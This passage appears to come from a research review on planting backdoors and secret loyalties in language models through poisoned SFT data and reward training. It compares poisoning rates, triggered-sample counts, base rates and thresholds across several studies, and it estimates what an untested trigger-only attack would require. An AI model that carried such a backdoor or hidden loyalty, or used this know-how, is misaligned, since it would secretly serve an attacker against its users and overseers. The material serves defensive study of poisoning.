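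Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, the model can associate the trait with either one. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the task, so the model associates the trait with the trigger. The same thing may have happened in the server experiments, where the SFT data also combined triggered examples with many clean ones. However, the effect Clarke and colleagues measured was modest, and their models were small.

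### How many planted examples were needed

Lai and colleagues found that reward training amplified the triggered backdoor after only 9 planted demonstrations in Haiku and 30 in Qwen3-8B. They don't attribute the difference to any one cause, because the models differ in size, design and training process.

Haiku also had little chance to explore in its triggered runs, which used 16 responses per step for 100 to 200 steps, or at most 800 groups of four. Without any learning, the base rate would have to be about 1% for 35 of those groups to contain a call. Either the nine examples had already made calls that common on triggered training problems, or Haiku can learn from fewer successes than the puzzle models. The unconditional runs used 512 responses per step for 313 steps, so a base rate of about 0.02% would have been enough to produce 35 such groups.

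Lai and colleagues report that the triggered attack on Qwen3-8B "transitions sharply" at 40 to 45 planted examples, while the unconditional attack needs about 3,000 to reach a similar level. These figures probably describe the call rate after SFT alone. Reward training amplified a triggered backdoor planted with 30 examples and an unconditional one planted with 500, so neither threshold can be the minimum for amplification. Lai and colleagues suggest the unconditional attack needs more examples because it has to overcome the model's strong tendency to answer directly on every prompt, rather than only on the few that contain the trigger.

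SFT can also install the entire backdoor, so that reward training adds little. In a test of nine triggers, Qwen3-8B models trained on the most specific ones called the server on 94% to 95% of triggered prompts and 0% to 18% of other prompts before any reward training. With the least specific triggers, the models called it on 28% to 29% of prompts without the trigger, close to the 32% for a model poisoned without a trigger. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also ran SFT before GRPO in *Sleeper Cell*. SFT brought the success rate of their triggered tool call to 98.1%, and GRPO with a reward written by the attacker raised it only to 99.6%.

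### A checkpoint that reward did not amplify

In their most informative comparison, Lai and colleagues gave the same 600 steps of reward training to a model from an SFT run with a lower poisoning rate, 2%. Its call rate did not rise. The server was just as accurate and the checker gave the same reward for a correct answer, so the incentive to call the server was the same. The difference was how strongly SFT had planted the behavior.

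This is close to the experiment missing from the attacks on preference training, since it varies the strength of the demonstrations while keeping the target behavior and reward fixed. The result suggests that exploration is the obstacle. If the run used the listed batch size, 600 steps would contain 9,600 groups of four. Based on the puzzle experiments, the chance of success would be about 10% at a base rate of 0.03%, 50% at 0.09% and 90% at 0.2%. All three rates look like zero in a test on a few hundred prompts, so two models that seem equally clean after SFT could end up behaving very differently.

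However, a single failed run is limited evidence, because chance has a large influence on the outcome near the threshold. Of the 210 puzzle runs in which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied how rare the right move was, 138 learned it for none of the nine rules, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. The same starting model could succeed with one group size and fail with another. Repeating the failed run several times and counting the calls in each would show whether the model couldn't learn the behavior or the run failed by chance.

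The 2% figure is also hard to interpret. Lai and colleagues state elsewhere that the planted examples made up less than 1% of the SFT data, which doesn't fit with 2% being a low rate. The percentages may refer to different totals. The comparison between a stronger and a weaker seed still holds, but it doesn't establish 2% as a general threshold.

A similar threshold, this time in pre-training data, appeared in a harmless experiment. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems, most of them set in one kind of story. They varied how many of the simplest problems, those with only two operations, used a second kind of story. Then they ran GRPO on problems from both settings, with up to 20 operations. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training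 data, GRPO failed to transfer the skill to that setting, but at 1% the skill transferred even to the hardest problems.

The planted material in that case was only a component of the final behavior, since the models had never seen a long problem in the second setting before the reward stage. But they had learned to solve long problems in the first setting and could combine the two. In the server attack, the SFT examples showed the complete behavior. The successful 1% and the failed 2% are shares of very different kinds of data, so they are not directly comparable.

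### Reward with no planted examples

Lai and colleagues also ran the reward stage on Qwen3-8B with no planted examples. The model never called the server, even though the problems and reward function were the same as in the successful runs and a call would have increased its reward just as much.

This control shows that the planted examples were necessary here. At the listed length of 240 steps, the model would have written about 15,000 responses without ever producing the right command. But the result is weak evidence about target behaviors in general. To call the server, the model has to produce a specific address it has never seen, in response to a prompt that doesn't mention any tools. The base rate of such a call is practically zero, unlike the base rate of complying with harmful requests.

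The control was part of an experiment on what else the model can learn from calling the server. Along with each correct answer, the server sent an unrelated coding question with an insecure solution. The model copied this text into its response, and GRPO reinforced it along with the correct answer, although the text earned no reward. Lai and colleagues then tested the models on 300 held-out coding prompts and counted only responses in which the model did not call the server.

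| Planted examples in Qwen3-8B | Insecure code before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 80 | 4% | 26% |
| 100 | 6% | 52% |
| 300 | 6% | 72% |

In Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, an open model that received 30 to 50 planted examples, the rate rose from 8–12% to 18–22%. A similar attempt to plant a brand preference failed on Haiku, which refuses to promote brands.

The server's text is a demonstration delivered mid-episode, and works somewhat like the worked examples in Guo and colleagues' prompts. The control without planted examples removed both the calls and the insecure text, so it can't show what the calls alone would have done. A server that returned only correct answers would be a better comparison, although such answers seem unlikely to teach the model this flaw. The habit also isn't a backdoor, because it has no trigger.

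### Why reward needs something to select

An equation from evolutionary biology describes both how the planted behavior spread and why the control stayed at zero. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, it reduces to

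Δp = p(1 − p) · (ω₁ − ω₀)

Here p is the share of responses with the trait. A training step multiplies each response's probability by some factor, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the averages of that factor over responses with and without the trait. The product p(1 − p), which also appeared in the simple model of training, is zero when no response has the trait, as in the control, and small when few do.

The equation doesn't include the reason a response becomes more likely, which could be its own reward or an update made on a different prompt, among other causes. A trait that never appears in the rollouts can therefore still spread if its probability isn't exactly zero, as in the puzzle run where a model learned a switch it had never tried.

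Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a behavior that resembles consulting the server but that nobody had planted. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When 50% of the suggestions were right, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Two of three runs did so at both 75% and 90%, and none did at 10% or 25%.

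Exploration was easy here, because even random guessing among four options matches the suggestion a quarter of the time. But following suggestions was far from the best policy. A model trained without them learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, while a model that always follows them is right only as often as they are. The runs that went wrong seem to have settled on the habit that earned reward first, much as in the earlier three-action example.

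## Comparing the cases: poisoning rates, samples and rewarded behaviors

Rando and Tramèr needed a poisoning rate of about 5% to install their backdoor, Guo and colleagues about 2%, and Kiourti and colleagues only 0.025%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because they count preference pairs, training prompts and game states, respectively, and each depends on how much clean data surrounds the poison. The 200-fold gap between the highest and lowest rates therefore doesn't mean that an Atari agent is 200 times easier to backdoor than a chat model. A more informative measure is how often the learner acted with the trigger present and received a reward for it.

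### Counting triggered samples

In the Llama 2 experiments, 10% poisoning meant 4,253 poisoned comparisons, so 5% meant about 2,127. PPO reused the prompts from those comparisons. If the model wrote one response to each prompt, one epoch at 5% poisoning contained about 2,127 triggered responses. Guo and colleagues' 200 poisoned prompts produced 8,000 triggered responses. The Atari agents took one action in each of 20,000 triggered states.

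Ranking the cases by count reverses their ranking by percentage. The Atari rate looks tiny mainly because training lasted 80 million states. Even within Guo and colleagues' study, the same 200 prompts make up 2.4% of the mathematics data and 1.5% of the larger science data.

The samples also differ in how often they show the target behavior before any learning. In Breakout, random play would hit the target action in about 5,000 of the 20,000 states. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful response within eight tries 23.5% of the time. At that rate, Guo and colleagues' 8,000 responses would include between 235 and 1,880 harmful ones, depending on how many of the eight responses in each successful group were harmful. The selection of prompts probably raised the real number. Rando and Tramèr don't report a base rate. If it was 1%, about 21 of their 2,127 responses would have been harmful at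 the start, and if it was 10%, about 213.

A similar estimate is possible for Lai and colleagues, whose trigger was an instruction already present in common multiple-choice problems. Their Qwen3-8B run had produced about 14,000 responses by step 220. If the trigger appeared in two or three of the five equally large problem sets, between 5,600 and 8,400 of those responses followed a triggered prompt. At a base rate of 1%, the model would have called the attacker's server 56 to 84 times without any learning.

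### What the count leaves unexplained

The number of triggered samples doesn't determine success by itself. In the Llama 2 experiments, two PPO epochs at a 3% poisoning rate contained about 2,550 triggered responses, 20% more than one epoch at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor.

The weaker reward at 3% may explain this. In triggered test pairs, the reward model preferred the harmful response over the harmless one by 23.6 percentage points at 3% and 43.6 points at 5%. Multiplying this margin by the number of triggered responses gives a rough measure of how strongly training rewarded harmful behavior overall. The result is about 600 for two epochs at 3% and 930 for one epoch at 5%, which matches the order of the results.

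The measure doesn't reliably predict success, though. One epoch at 4% scores about 670, more than the two epochs at 3%, but it produced no backdoor. The lead doesn't reflect how far apart the two scores were, and a repeat of either run might have come out differently.

Competition from ordinary prompts was also stronger at 3%, with about 32 ordinary responses for every triggered one, compared with 19 at 5%.

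In other cases, too, the number of poisoned samples did not by itself determine whether the attack succeeded. Guo and colleagues' attack had almost no effect without the filter for successful prompts, even though there were still 8,000 triggered responses.

By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the server on about 73% of held-out triggered prompts by step 100, after only 1,600 training responses. Under the same assumption about the problem sets, 640 to 960 of those responses were to prompts with the trigger, fewer than the 1,276 in Rando and Tramèr's unsuccessful single epoch at 3%. The planted examples and the accurate server probably made up for the smaller number.

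So the effect of the number of samples depends on the base rate, the size and consistency of the reward, and what the other training data reinforces. More samples can still help when those are fixed, as the second PPO epoch did at 3%.

### When the share of poison matters

Experiments with supervised fine-tuning help explain why some attacks seem to depend on the percentage of poisoned examples and others on their number. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text that still subtly conveyed fondness for a country or a public figure after they had filtered out open references. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, which kept the poisoned share at 40%.

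Lamerton and Roger (2026) got a different result for a conditional behavior in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to favor a particular politician in certain conversations and behave normally in others. They kept exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000 and added ordinary conversations to reduce the poisoned share from 12.5% to 6.25% and then 3.125%. The behavior appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of suitable test conversations, respectively. These differences are within sampling error, so the fourfold dilution had little clear effect.

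A reader replying to Draganov and colleagues suggested as an explanation that their attack changes the model's attitude everywhere, so training on every clean example counteracts it. An attack with a rare trigger would change behavior only on inputs that the clean data doesn't contain, so training on that data would do little to undo it.

The same reasoning fits Guo and colleagues' attack, in which the amount of clean data hardly mattered. It fits the Llama 2 experiments less well, since their trigger was also rare. In those experiments, however, the ordinary prompts were requests for the same kind of harmful help, and the model was rewarded for refusing them.

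### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. "Unknown" means the published results don't give the figure or enough information to estimate it. In the language-model rows, the reward arrives after the whole response.

| Case | Target behavior | Base rate under trigger | Demonstrations | Limit on reward | Delay before reward | Triggered samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
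| Rando and Tramèr, 5% | Comply with harmful requests | Unknown | SFT examples | None stated | Whole response | About 2,100 responses | Backdoor |
| Wang and colleagues, RankPoison | Write longer answers | Common | None | None stated | Whole response | Unknown | About 7 extra tokens due to trigger |
| Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Comply and solve the problem | 23.5% within eight tries | Worked examples in prompt | 0 to 1 | Whole response | 8,000 responses | 65% within eight tries |
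| Ji and colleagues, bi-GRPO | Comply with harmful requests | Unknown | None | Set by attacker | Whole response | Unknown | 99–100% |
| Shen and colleagues, reward only | Give a convincing wrong answer | Unknown; wrong answers of any kind common | None | Set by attacker | Whole response | Unknown | 99% wrong, none convincing |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Call a server | About 1% | SFT examples | 0 to 1 | Whole response | 5,600–8,400 responses (estimate) | 30% |
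| Lai and colleagues, no planted examples | Call a server | Practically zero | None | 0 to 1 | Whole response | About 15,000 responses, with or without trigger | Never appeared |
| Kiourti and colleagues, weak attacker, Breakout | Make one of four moves | About 25% | None | −1 to +1 | None | 20,000 states | Backdoor |
| SleeperNets, six tasks | Take a fixed action | Unknown | None | None | None | Up to 0.5% of steps | 100% |
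| Q-Incept, CAGE-2 | Do nothing | Unknown | Rewritten record | Normal range | None | 1% of steps | 93% |

The base rate column has the most gaps, although the theory of exploration depends on base rate more than on any other quantity. The successful attacks without demonstrations rewarded behaviors that were common or probably easy to find. Among the attacks that targeted behaviors known to be rare, the successful one used planted examples. The one without them failed, but its target was practically impossible to guess.

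### The combination nobody has tested

In none of these cases did an attacker try to install a complex behavior with a negligible base rate using a short arbitrary trigger, a bounded reward and no demonstrations. Every successful attack relaxed at least one of these conditions. Ji and colleagues came close with a short trigger and no examples, but they controlled the whole training process, and their target behavior, compliance, is comparatively easy to find through exploration. Kiourti and colleagues' weak attacker had a bounded reward and supplied no demonstrations, but the target was one of four possible moves.

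A calculation gives some idea of how much harder the untested case could be. Suppose the target behavior has three independent parts, each of which the model produces 5% of the time. All three then occur together in 0.0125% of responses, so about one in every 1,000 groups of eight responses contains a complete success. If only complete successes earn a reward, and the puzzle experiments' threshold of about 35 successful groups applies, the attacker would need about 35,000 triggered groups, compared with the 1,000 that Guo and colleagues used.

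This figure describes how hard exploration is under one kind of reward and isn't a general minimum. Rewarding each part of the behavior could shorten the search considerably. But a behavior that must adapt to many situations may need successes in more than one of them before it generalizes.

A short, meaningless trigger word is harder to install because, unlike Guo and colleagues' long instructions, it is unlikely to raise the base rate of the rewarded behavior. The model also has to learn from the reward that the word matters.

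### Do goals take more data than fixed responses?

Secret loyalties are a particularly complex target. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed tendency, deliberately given to a model, to advance a specific actor's interests. It classifies these loyalties by how broad a range of conditions activates them and how freely the model chooses its actions. A conventional backdoor is narrow on both measures, with a fixed trigger and a fixed response.

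In a series of forum posts in February 2026, Kwon argued that a loyalty probably takes more training data to install than a fixed response. A simple backdoor only has to link a pattern to an output, while a loyal model has to work out what would serve the actor it is loyal to in situations the training data doesn't cover, and be disposed to do it.

One respondent objected that a pretrained model already encodes who most plausible actors are, what they want and how a loyal agent would behave. A short instruction could make the model act on that knowledge, so training might only need to link existing behavior to a cue. Kwon agreed that the knowledge was already there but maintained that a lasting disposition would be harder to train than a fixed response, though how much harder remained an open question. *AI Integrity* (2026) also calls it unclear whether poisoned pretraining data can install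 sophisticated loyalties, because they may require precise changes in behavior.

This objection is about data poisoning in general and mostly concerns training on examples. It is weaker for attacks through rewards. A model may have learned how a loyal agent would act and still almost never act that way unprompted, leaving almost nothing to reward. A prompt that asks for loyal behavior could elicit it during training, but the model would then have to carry the behavior over to prompts that contain only the trigger.

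Lamerton and Roger provide some evidence for Kwon's view, though only for SFT. They trained a model to encourage users who already held extreme views to act on them, but only when doing so would help a chosen politician. This narrow loyalty reached 70% to 77% only with the full set of about 60,000 conversations. In the same model and with similar training settings, a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence went from rare to common between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896.

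They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behavior. But the trigger was more complex too. An exact phrase triggered the fixed response, while the loyal model had to recognize a user's views and judge whom the proposed action would help. The loyalty also conflicted with safety training, and its training and test conversations came from different language models. The roughly 67-fold difference in the number of examples therefore can't be attributed to the behavior's complexity alone.

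Much of the 7B model's training data taught it when not to act. When trained only on conversations that called for loyal behavior, the model showed loyalty in 77% of suitable conversations, slightly more often than when trained on the full data. But it also showed loyalty in 22% of conversations without the activating condition and 19% of those about a different politician. Adding examples of refusal in those situations reduced the two rates to 1.5% and zero.

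Draganov and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed measure of how hard a target behavior is to train and can't predict how much poison a target will need. For a reward-only attack, researchers would also need to measure how often the model shows the behavior beforehand. That frequency could differ greatly between two targets that seem equally complex to a person.

### Where a rewarded behavior appears

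Even a behavior that reward strengthens easily may not stay tied to the condition under which it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental example from training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to favor answers mentioning goblins and gremlins, and it applied only when the system prompt asked for that personality. As the mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

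The two-parameter sketch used earlier predicts less spread to ordinary prompts than this. If a behavior is rare and nothing penalizes it when the trigger is absent, a fourfold rise under the trigger should come with about a twofold rise on ordinary prompts. A nearly equal proportional rise on both kinds of prompt means that almost all of the learning went into the tendency they share.

In ChatGPT, goblin mentions still looked strongly tied to the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest. If training increased mentions by the same proportion with and without the personality, it would preserve an existing gap but not create one. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, so it may have made goblins more likely before the reward had any effect. A meaningless trigger wouldn't make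 the rewarded behavior more likely beforehand, so a model trained with the same kind of reward might show the behavior about equally often with and without the trigger.

The goblin episode can't show how selective a deliberate attack would be, because it had no attacker and OpenAI doesn't give the mention rates during training. Ji and colleagues kept their backdoor selective by rewarding safe answers whenever the trigger was absent, but the goblin episode had no equivalent reward for answers without the Nerdy personality. Reusing the model's own text in training may also have helped spread the mentions. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, and OpenAI found many examples containing those words in GPT-5.5's SFT data.
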